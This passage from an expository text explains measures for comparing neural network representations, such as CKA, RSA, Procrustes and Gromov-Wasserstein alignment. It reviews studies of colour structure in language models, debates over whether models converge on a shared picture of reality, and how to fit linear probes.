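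Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell addressed the problem of different spaces in an experiment described in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2000. They trained small networks to sort colour samples into categories from measurements of reflected light. The networks received the measurements in different encodings and had different numbers of hidden units (the units between input and output), so the dimensions of one network had no obvious counterparts in another. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell computed the distances between the hidden activations for pairs of samples, then correlated these distances across networks. They didn't have to match the dimensions first, because a distance is a single number however many dimensions the space has. Networks that had learned the task arranged the samples in similar ways.

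Churchland used the result in his defence, but Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded. The experiment answers the claim that positions in different spaces cannot be compared. But Laakso and Cottrell knew which activation in one network went with which in another because they had shown both networks the same samples. The pairing came from what caused the activations, as it does when a researcher assigns a vector to the word she typed. The correlation also does not establish what the activations are about. Two networks that represented mixtures of wavelengths could match each other as closely as two that represented colours. The problem of separating concepts from beliefs also remains, because anything that affects the activations can affect the distances between them.

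### Other measures

Most other measures start from two tables. Let X be a table of activations with a row for each item and a column for each unit in a layer, and let Y be the same kind of table for another network, or a table of coordinates such as latitude and longitude. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first to centre the points on zero. ‖M‖ denotes the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a table M.

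**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this measure for comparing neural networks, and cited Laakso and Cottrell among the work they built on. In its simplest form, the similarity of two items is the dot product of their vectors: one multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. CKA then compares the two tables of similarities:

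CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.975 for the four items above. A common variant replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off along a bell curve as the distance grows.

**Procrustes distance.** One turns or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, where Q ranges over rotations and reflections.

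A perfect match scores 0. The four items need no rotation, and after centring they score 0.87. If one table has fewer columns than the other, zeros can fill the missing columns.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA).** One looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v.

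One then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. When each table has a single column, as in the example, this average is the ordinary correlation between the positions, 0.988.

**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap.** For each of n items, one finds its k nearest neighbours in both systems and counts how many they have in common. If N(i) and N′(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i, the score is

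(1/nk) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)|.

With k = 1, the four items score 0.75, because B's nearest neighbour is A in the first system and C in the second. With k = 2, they score 1. The scale at which the score measures agreement depends on the number of items as well as on k. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding items while keeping k fixed makes the nearest neighbours closer, so the score reflects agreement over shorter distances.

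**Gromov-Wasserstein alignment.** All the measures so far require someone to say which item in one system goes with which in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment searches for the pairing itself. Let D and D′ be the tables of distances, and let Γ be a table whose entry Γᵢₖ is the weight with which item i in the first system goes with item k in the second. The search is for the Γ that gives the minimum

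min Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If i goes with k and j goes with l, the distance between i and j should be close to the distance between k and l. For the four items, pairing A with A, B with B and so on gives squared differences that add up to 3 over the six pairs. Swapping B and C raises the total to 11, and no other pairing does as well as the original. The distances alone are thus enough to recover the right labels.

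This method reassigns items until the structures fit. The researcher uses the real labels only afterwards, to count how many items the method paired correctly. That count estimates how far the structure alone determines which state goes with which item. For the four colours arranged in a square, eight pairings would fit equally well.

### What each score ignores

A score is invariant to a change in the activations if the change leaves the score the same. For measures that use distances, the table assumes Euclidean distances, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for Gromov-Wasserstein alignment.

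| Measure | Rotating or reflecting all points | Scaling all points equally | Adding one vector to every point | Any invertible linear map | Changing distances but not their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with rank correlation | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Changes, unless one standardises size | Changes, unless one centres the points | Changes | Changes |
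| Mean canonical correlation | Same | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Gromov-Wasserstein alignment | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |

In RSA, the entries in each distance matrix depend on which distance is used, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which point in nearly the same direction. Their Euclidean distance is unchanged, but their cosine distance falls from 1 to less than 0.01.

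Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which differences between two arrangements count as differences in structure. Even rotation is not always harmless. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors built so that each axis is a scale between opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating those vectors destroys the meaning of the axes but doesn't change any score in the table.

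Invariance to invertible linear maps is more controversial. Such a map can stretch the space in one direction and squeeze it in another, as long as the change is reversible. Suppose an engineer doubles one unit's activations and halves every weight that carries them to the next layer. The network's output does not change, so one could argue that a measure of structure should not change either. This is a reason to prefer canonical correlation. It also raises a difficulty for the view that a correspondence counts only if the network exploits it. If the output stays the same while the Euclidean distances change, it is not obvious that the network was using those distances.

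Kornblith and colleagues argue that invariance to all such maps discards too much. They prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are items, any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every set of activations in which no item's vector is a weighted sum of the others (that is, every set of full rank). In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear map can move 93 such points to any other 93 positions. A study of 93 colours would therefore find a perfect canonical correlation between a language model's activations and colour space, even if someone had shuffled the colours.

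They add that training is sensitive to stretching. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of greatest variation, so the relative sizes of directions seem to carry information. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions a related worry that batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales a layer's activations, changes what a network does even though it applies an invertible linear map.

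Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures by training ten image classifiers of the same design from different starting weights. They used each measure to find the most similar layer in one network for each layer of another, and counted how often the two layers were in the same position. They were in the same position 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 1.4% and 10.6% of the time with two versions of canonical correlation. This is good evidence for CKA if layers in the same position really do have the most similar structure, which is a plausible assumption. CKA's advantage also depends on the type of network, since all the measures did reasonably well when the researchers repeated the test on transformers.

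Two measures can also disagree because one is stricter than the other. Shi and colleagues arrange measures by how much information about the distances they use. The distances determine their own order, and the order determines each item's nearest neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. Two models might therefore match on neighbours but not on distances, and both measurements could be correct. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated activations can score well above zero, so none of these scores means much without a baseline.

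### Colour words in early language models

Colour is a convenient test because people have measured its structure in detail. CIELAB is a system of colour coordinates whose three axes run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. Its designers intended the distance between two colours to approximate how different they look. A language model trained only on text receives no visual input, so any match between its vectors and CIELAB has to come from how people write.

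Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Their colour data came from a study in which 51 Americans named each of 330 colour chips. They kept the 18 most common names and placed each in the CIELAB colour space at the average position of the chips given that name. For the models, they averaged the vectors for each name over 366 simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red", with the same objects for every colour. They also tried sentences from the web and the colour word alone.

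Abdou and colleagues then applied RSA with Kendall's τ. In the simple sentences, the best layer of BERT reached 0.24 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.23. For two randomly chosen pairs of colours, this means the same pair is more alike in both the model and CIELAB about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained. The models thus contain some of the structure of colour, but most of the fine detail does not match. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order within such clusters did not match consistently.

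Simpler methods found some of the same structure. Counts of which words occur within three words of a colour name reached 0.17, and fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, reached 0.23. By this measure, BERT's processing of whole sentences added almost nothing to what fixed word vectors contained. The gap was slightly larger in a second test, in which Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB coordinates and measured how much better it did on the real colours than on shuffled ones. The best layer of BERT scored 0.76 and fastText 0.72.

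Williams discusses this study as evidence that language models have structures that correspond to something beyond language. He worries that such a match may be a by-product, and the result for fastText makes this a serious worry here. If people use "violet" and "purple" in similar phrases, a model that tracks phrases will place the two words close together whether or not it represents colours.

### Matching colours without labels

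Two structures can correlate highly and still match poorly. Suppose two systems both put every red closer to every other red than to any blue. Their structures will correlate substantially even if one system has scrambled the shades of red. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, cite an earlier case in which the correlation was 0.95 but no individual items aligned.

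To test for a finer match, they used judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. Participants rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, identifying each colour by its hexadecimal code, a string such as #9B081A that gives the amounts of red, green and blue. They averaged five runs for each model. For comparison, they computed the distances between the colours in CIELAB and in RGB, the system the codes are based on.

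They then compared each table of ratings or distances with the ratings from people with typical vision, first by RSA and then by Gromov-Wasserstein alignment:

| Compared with people with typical vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

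Guessing would match about one colour in 93. By correlation, GPT-4 looks only slightly better than CIELAB, but the alignment without labels paired 85 of GPT-4's colours correctly and only four of CIELAB's. GPT-4 was therefore doing more than computing distances between colour codes with a standard formula. It had apparently learned something about how people judge colours, from text or perhaps from images, since its training may have included both.

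A low matching rate, like the one for CIELAB, can occur even when two structures are alike in most respects. The alignment search can stop at many different points, so Kawakita and colleagues may not have found the best alignment, even though they ran the search 500 times for each comparison and kept the best result. A nearly symmetrical structure can also match well in several orientations, and a small difference may be enough to make the wrong one fit best. A rate of 91.4% is harder to dismiss, because the search never had access to the labels.

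The experiment used GPT-4's answers, not its activation vectors, which OpenAI had not made available. Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4's internal representations of colour resemble humans'. A model could arrange colours internally in a quite different way and still learn to give human-like ratings.

Their results also affect how to interpret studies that use CIELAB as the target, because a model that reproduced the human judgements perfectly would still have a rank correlation with CIELAB of only 0.71. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) observes that colour spaces, similarity ratings, colour categories and performance on colour tasks each capture a different aspect of colour perception. A model may therefore match one but not another.

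### Colour in the layers of newer models

Two studies from 2026 examine the internal states of newer models small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave several models prompts containing hexadecimal codes and compared the final vector at every layer with human similarity judgements. They measured the match using RSA and a score based on Procrustes alignment of two-dimensional maps. In three of the models, the match with human colour judgements peaked in the early-middle layers and then declined. In a fourth, Qwen-3-4B, it also rose and fell but recovered briefly in later layers. At the peak, the vectors formed a recognisable colour circle.

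The codes may account for part of this. They list amounts of red, green and blue, and in the data of Kawakita and colleagues, RGB distances alone correlated at 0.60 with human judgements. A model could reach a similar figure by interpreting the digits, without having learned anything about how colours look. Singh and Chopra also tested emotions, musical pitches and tastes. For taste, the maps lined up well but the correlation between individual distances was low, so reporting only one of the two measures would have been misleading. Singh and Chopra caution that a similar geometry is not evidence of human-like perception.

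Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used people's descriptions of colours instead of colour codes. They used CKA to compare the layers of six models with CIELAB. In one test, they drew five samples of 122 English descriptions and averaged the scores for the five text-only models. The models' highest scores were between 0.20 and 0.26, and their scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer.

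For three of the five models, the highest score came at layer 0, before attention has mixed in any context. This agrees with what Abdou and colleagues found for fastText. Much of the match with colour seems to come from individual words, and later processing weakens it. Singh and Chopra may have found the peak in a later layer because a model has to combine several tokens before a hexadecimal code can indicate a colour.

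The wording of the descriptions strongly affects the scores. On a larger set of descriptions, those with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues also compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages. At layer 0, the languages agreed with one another at 0.56 to 0.71, far more than with CIELAB. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages and only weakly tied to perception. However, some of the agreement may come from spellings that related languages share. "Orange" is the same string in English and French, so a model can start with the same vector for both.

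A layer can contain information about colour even if its CKA score is low. Loyola and colleagues trained probes to tell warm colours from cool ones, and the best, at layer 6 of Mistral-7B, was right 96.7% of the time. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, and these may have more to do with grammar or word frequency than with colour. Colour could occupy a few of the remaining directions, where a probe can find it. In BERT, Abdou and colleagues needed only 30 to 40 dimensions to explain most of the variation in CIELAB coordinates that the full vectors explained.

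Loyola and colleagues nevertheless argue that a layer's match with CIELAB predicts how well probes will do on colour tasks. For one model and one task, the correlation across layers was 0.70. But they computed 120 such correlations, using several measures, tasks and models, and only 15 were statistically significant. About six would be expected by chance if there were no relationship and the tests were independent.

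## Checking a match against chance, and what agreement between models shows

On several common similarity measures, two unrelated sets of activations score well above zero, and this chance score rises as networks get wider and deeper. Researchers who compare small models with large ones can therefore mistake a rise in the chance score for a rise in similarity. This matters most for the claim that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, which some researchers explain by saying that the networks are all converging on the structure of reality.

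### Why unrelated activations score above zero

Suppose two layers each produce d random numbers for each of n items, and the two sets of numbers are unrelated. Each column in the first layer's table of activations will still correlate slightly with each column in the second's, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. CKA squares these accidental correlations before adding them, so they accumulate instead of cancelling out. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA therefore grows roughly as d/n. With 100 columns per layer and 1,000 items, it is about 0.1.

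This approximation works only when d is much smaller than n, since CKA cannot exceed 1. For independent random numbers with equal variance, d/(n + d) is more accurate. Two unrelated layers of this kind with 4,096 units each would have a CKA of about 0.8 on 1,024 items.

Trained networks usually have a lower chance level, because their activations vary mostly along a few directions. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of linear CKA over all ways of pairing the items at random:

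√(P(X) · P(Y)) / (n − 1).

P is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a layer's activations vary along. To compute it, one adds up the variances along the layer's principal directions, squares the total and divides by the sum of the squared variances. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and d if the activations vary equally along d directions. Two layers that each have a participation ratio of 20 would score about 0.02 by chance on 1,024 items.

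The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width. If two systems are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in one system has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Searching through layers for the best match raises scores on every measure. Researchers often don't know in advance where two models will be most alike, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model, that means 768 comparisons. If 100 independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of passing some threshold, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues built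 artificial "models" out of random numbers, the highest CKA score was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

### Calibrating a score

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items. Suppose a researcher compares a vision model's activations for some pictures with a language model's activations for their captions.

1. Compute the score with each picture paired with its own caption. If the analysis involves a search through layers, take the highest score.
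2. Pair the pictures with the captions at random and repeat the whole analysis, including the search. Use the same random pairing for all layers.
3. Do this many times, for example 200.
4. Put the observed score and the 200 shuffled scores in order. The threshold τ for a 5% significance level is the 191st of these 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
5. Rescale the observed score s, where s_max is the highest value the measure can take:

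s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0).

In an invented example, the observed score is 0.30, the threshold is 0.20 and the maximum is 1. The calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. An observed score of 0.20 or less would become 0, and a perfect score would remain 1.

Shuffling removes only the information about which picture goes with which caption and leaves each model's activations unchanged, so the researcher doesn't need a separate formula for the chance level of each measure. But she has to repeat the search through layers for each shuffle, because in the artificial models, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gave inflated scores.

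The method assumes that the items are interchangeable. Ten photographs of the same bridge are not independent evidence, so if the items come in groups, the shuffling has to take the groups into account. A calibrated score above zero can also reflect a very crude match. Two models that both separated birds from bridges, but arranged the items within each group at random, would score well above the shuffled pairings.

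### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Early research on similarity between networks mostly concerned computer vision. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the best-known attempt to extend it began in early 2023 in Phillip Isola's laboratory, where Minyoung Huh was a graduate student. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows that real things cast on a wall. In this comparison, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and Huh and colleagues suggest that both image and text models recover more of the scene as they grow.

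"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many visual tasks had more neighbours in common with each other than those that did badly. It also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, it checked whether the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more these neighbours overlapped. Language models whose neighbours overlapped more with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

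Huh and colleagues offer several explanations for convergence. One is that training on more tasks leaves a model with fewer options, because fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Another is that a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. They acknowledge that differences between the senses may limit convergence. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

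Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison between vision and language with 1,024 pictures and all 204 pairings of 17 vision models with 12 language models. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very short distances showed no match after calibration. The models thus seemed to share neighbours but not the distances to them.

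Gröger and colleagues used this evidence to propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. They acknowledge that no one knows what score would count as full convergence.

### How local is a neighbourhood?

In a set of 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and a language model on such a set, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When the search covered 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap fell to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might now find another car seen from the same angle, while a language model might find a caption about the same make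 of car, which is an equally sensible match.

Two vision models or two language models did not show this collapse, and still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. The overlap between vision and language models also remained stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours along with the number of items, so that they always compared the nearest 1%. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, and they argue that the "local" neighbourhoods in earlier studies are really broad categories. Among a million items, more capable language models overlapped more with DINOv2 on the nearest 10,000 neighbours but not on the nearest ten.

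Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pictures. If one measures capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the overlap levels off instead of continuing the earlier trend. The trend partly continues with tests closer to ordinary text prediction, so whether models are still converging depends partly on what one means by a more capable model.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether vision and language models differ in the details only because captions leave details out. They used computer-written captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into object categories. Longer captions raised the scores at first, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. By CKA, which depends mostly on the largest differences among items, a vision model and a language model scored 83% to 92% as high as two vision models. By RSA, which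 takes the whole ranking of distances into account, they scored only 51% to 58% as high. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They describe the models as having overlapping *Umwelten*. An *Umwelt*, a term they borrow from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, is the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.

### Spanning trees and distances

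Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of being local or global from the effect of using distances, by testing a global measure that ignores them. The measure uses each model's minimum spanning tree, which joins all n items by n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

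The earlier worked example shows how tree overlap differs from neighbour overlap. Its four items, A, B, C and D, lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one system and at 0, 2, 3 and 7 in the other. In both, the tree links A to B, B to C and C to D, so the tree overlap is 1, whereas the overlap of single nearest neighbours was 0.75.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap remained above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues take this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, giving each link the weight

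w = exp(−|log a − log b| / t),

where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. With t = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for about 0.39. At this setting, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. With t = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the rise with model size flattened too.

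### Criteria of different strength

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies reach different conclusions largely because they apply criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. Agreement on distances is stronger than agreement on neighbours. But neighbours and the spanning tree do not determine each other, so neither of these criteria is stronger. This order is a lattice if any two criteria have a weakest criterion stronger than both and a strongest criterion weaker than both.

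The "lattice representation hypothesis" holds that what two models share is the set of criteria they meet. It is closer to a way of organising the evidence than to a prediction, since it is compatible with almost any experimental result. But it helps locate the gap in the original argument, which is that Huh and colleagues' claim implies agreement on distances, near the top of the lattice, while most of their evidence concerns neighbours, near the bottom.

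Shi and colleagues accept that overlap between vision and language falls as the number of items grows, and found that it fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as they went from 256 to 16,384 pictures. They attribute this at least partly to the finer scale of comparison in a larger set. Their result is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, because models that share only coarse structure should fail to match at a finer scale.

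Their objection to the spanning-tree result is more damaging. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as the overlap of single nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance in almost all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size.

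They also question whether calibration really removes the trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the highest chance score of any pair of layers, and that pair need not be the one where the models are most alike. As an invented example, suppose a small model has an observed score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has 0.36 and 0.25. The observed score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.15. Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models, correlating model size with the highest CKA score over all pairs of layers:

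| Family | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated correlation kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is suggestive at best, since they tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. But the result shows that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of the calibration method.

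The trend in neighbour overlap is also uncertain. Huh and colleagues' procedure clips extreme activations before scaling each vector to the same length. With this procedure, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at the middle layer of BLOOMZ was 0.84. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping them, the correlation was −0.92. Unless there is an independent reason to clip activations, it is hard to say which figure describes the models.

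The models differ in which things they represent as more alike, and a difference in scale does not explain this. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models agree on the order of distances and merely use different scales, as a defender of global convergence might suggest. They fitted the distances in one model to those in another, first with a straight line and then with a curve that could take any shape as long as it never fell. For the typical pair of models, the curve explained less than 1% of the mismatch left by the straight line.

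### Translating between models without paired examples

The evidence of agreement is much stronger for text models of similar kinds. An embedding model converts a passage of text into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Vectors from different embedding models usually can't be compared directly, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system called vec2vec to translate between different models' vectors without showing it the same passage encoded by both.

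For each pair of models, vec2vec received vectors for a million passages from one model and for a million different passages from the other. Jha and colleagues trained it to meet four conditions together:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector that vec2vec translates into the other space and back should end up where it started.
- Encoding a vector and decoding it into its own space should also recover it.
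- Translation should preserve how similar the vectors are to one another.

None of these conditions requires knowing which vectors belong together. Jha and colleagues tested the system by translating the vectors for new passages and finding which of 8,192 vectors in the other space was closest to each translation. They report cosine similarities of up to 0.96 between translations and the correct vectors, and for some pairs of models the closest vector was always the correct one.

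Some of these successes were easy. For three of the models, GTE, Stella and E5, comparing the vectors without translating them already found the right match at least 99% of the time. Their axes agree, probably because all three build on the same earlier model, BERT. Pairs of models with different foundations are a better test. For these pairs, comparing untranslated vectors almost never worked, whereas vec2vec found the right match between 82% and 100% of the time. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment and similar methods did little better than guessing, even though Jha and colleagues gave them the vectors to be matched.

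The system was less reliable on text unlike its training data, which came from search questions and Wikipedia. It still did well on most pairs of models when the passages were tweets. On medical records, its accuracy fell to between 1% and 14% for several pairs. The worst case was translation from a model called GTR to one called E5, where only 1% of the closest matches were correct, although the average cosine similarity was still 0.82. Medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the right record but closer to a wrong one. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

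Later, *mini-vec2vec* (2025) used linear transformations to align embedding spaces. Other researchers have matched images with words without using paired examples. But Koepke and colleagues point out that these results come from restricted settings, such as pictures from 100 categories, and do not extend to realistic collections of images and text.

The translation results partly answer the earlier worry that structure alone cannot determine which vector goes with which item. Four colours arranged in a square have eight equally good assignments, but the structure of a million passages seems to have few symmetries, if any, that would produce wrong matches. The system can therefore find a vector's counterpart in another model, though this does not settle what either vector is about. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and modality, so their success is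 poor evidence that images and text lead to the same representation.

### From agreement to reality

If several witnesses independently tell the same story, the best explanation is often that it is true, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all read it in the same newspaper. The argument that models converge because they represent reality similarly depends on how independent the models are.

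Different models' training data are not very independent. Language models often learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and the people who write captions have usually seen the pictures. Many people think Reno is east of Los Angeles, because Nevada is east of California. If this mistake is common enough in the training text, every language model might place Reno too far east, and a score that compares the models only with one another would not detect the error.

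Agreement between models also depends on the test items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because activations depend on both the model and its input data. If half the test pictures show birds and half show bridges, almost any competent model will separate them. A high score may then reflect the choice of pictures as much as anything the models have in common.

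Similar training can also produce agreement. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks to compress data and reconstruct it. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on distances or neighbours, even when both networks had large samples from the same source. With weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Both versions used the same kind of data, so the difference came from the training method. The effect may be weaker in realistic networks. Larger image classifiers trained on large datasets agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted.

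A third explanation is that models learn human categories. People decide which things to photograph, which features to mention and which objects share a name. Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between vision and language models is concentrated in a few broad directions and is strongest between the centres of ImageNet's categories. This is what one would expect if the models had learned how people classify things, but also if people classify things according to real differences, as they presumably do with birds and bridges. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because people selected or produced all the data.

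Landau and Keren object to the inference for a different reason. Even if only the world could explain the convergence, they argue, a similarity score would not determine what any particular state represents, and would leave Fodor's disjunction problem unsolved. They accept that the evidence supports the weaker conclusion that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To go further, they think, researchers have to identify the states that carry content and find out what later parts of the system do with them.

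A structural realist can answer part of this objection. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) defines structural realism as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them. The philosopher John Worrall defended a version of it on the grounds that mathematical structure often survives when scientists give up the entities in a theory. For example, scientists kept Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light after they abandoned the ether in which he thought light travelled. The realist could similarly say that networks recover relations among things in the world, without claiming that any single vector has a definite content. On this reading, differences between vision and language models don't count against realism, because a picture and a sentence show different parts of the structure.

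Culcu defines structural idealism as the view that people impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions. Culcu suggests that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should converge. But an idealist can also expect convergence if the networks all learn from people who impose the same structures. Convergence favours realism over idealism only where the two views predict different things, for example if models trained on measurements that people had not selected or described also agreed with language models.

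The realist also has to say which relation in the world corresponds to closeness between vectors, since Newman's argument shows that "some relation" is not enough. Huh and colleagues make their hypothesis substantive by naming a target, the joint distribution over events, which specifies how probable each combination of events is. But the comparisons of vision and language models measure how closely one model matches another, not the distribution itself. Colour and geography are easier cases, because researchers can check a model against similarities between colours and distances between cities that people have measured without using a neural network. Nobody has comparable measurements for everything that appears in Wikipedia's pictures.

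## Decoding a structure from a network's activations

A similarity score can miss a property that takes up only a few directions in activation space, as colour may in the models that Loyola and colleagues tested. A probe searches for those directions, but it learns from labelled examples, so its success may depend partly on the labels rather than on how the network organises its activations by itself.

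### How to fit and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to decode latitude from a language model.

1. She collects place names and labels each with its latitude.
2. She runs each name through the model, without changing the model's weights, and records the activation vector at one layer for the last token of the name.
3. She sets some of the places aside and uses the rest to fit a probe that predicts latitude from the vector.
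4. She applies the probe to the places she set aside and compares its predictions with the true latitudes.
5. She repeats this for the other layers.

A linear probe predicts latitude as a weighted sum of the d numbers in the vector, plus a constant:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b.

Researchers fit the probe by choosing the weights that minimize the squared errors. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred places whatever their labels are, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) and test the probe only on places not used to fit it. If the target is a category, the probe computes one weighted sum for each category and predicts the category with the largest sum.

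The weights of a linear probe for latitude define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation vector along this direction raises the predicted latitude at a steady rate, and moving it at right angles to the direction leaves the prediction unchanged. If the probe works on new places, projecting their vectors onto the direction puts the places roughly in order from south to north, with roughly the right spacing. Adding a second direction for longitude gives a map. The map is only a projection of the full arrangement, so two cities that are close together on it may be far apart in the thousands of other dimensions. A linear probe can therefore succeed even if the distances between whole vectors do not match distances on the ground.

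The usual score for a numerical target is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

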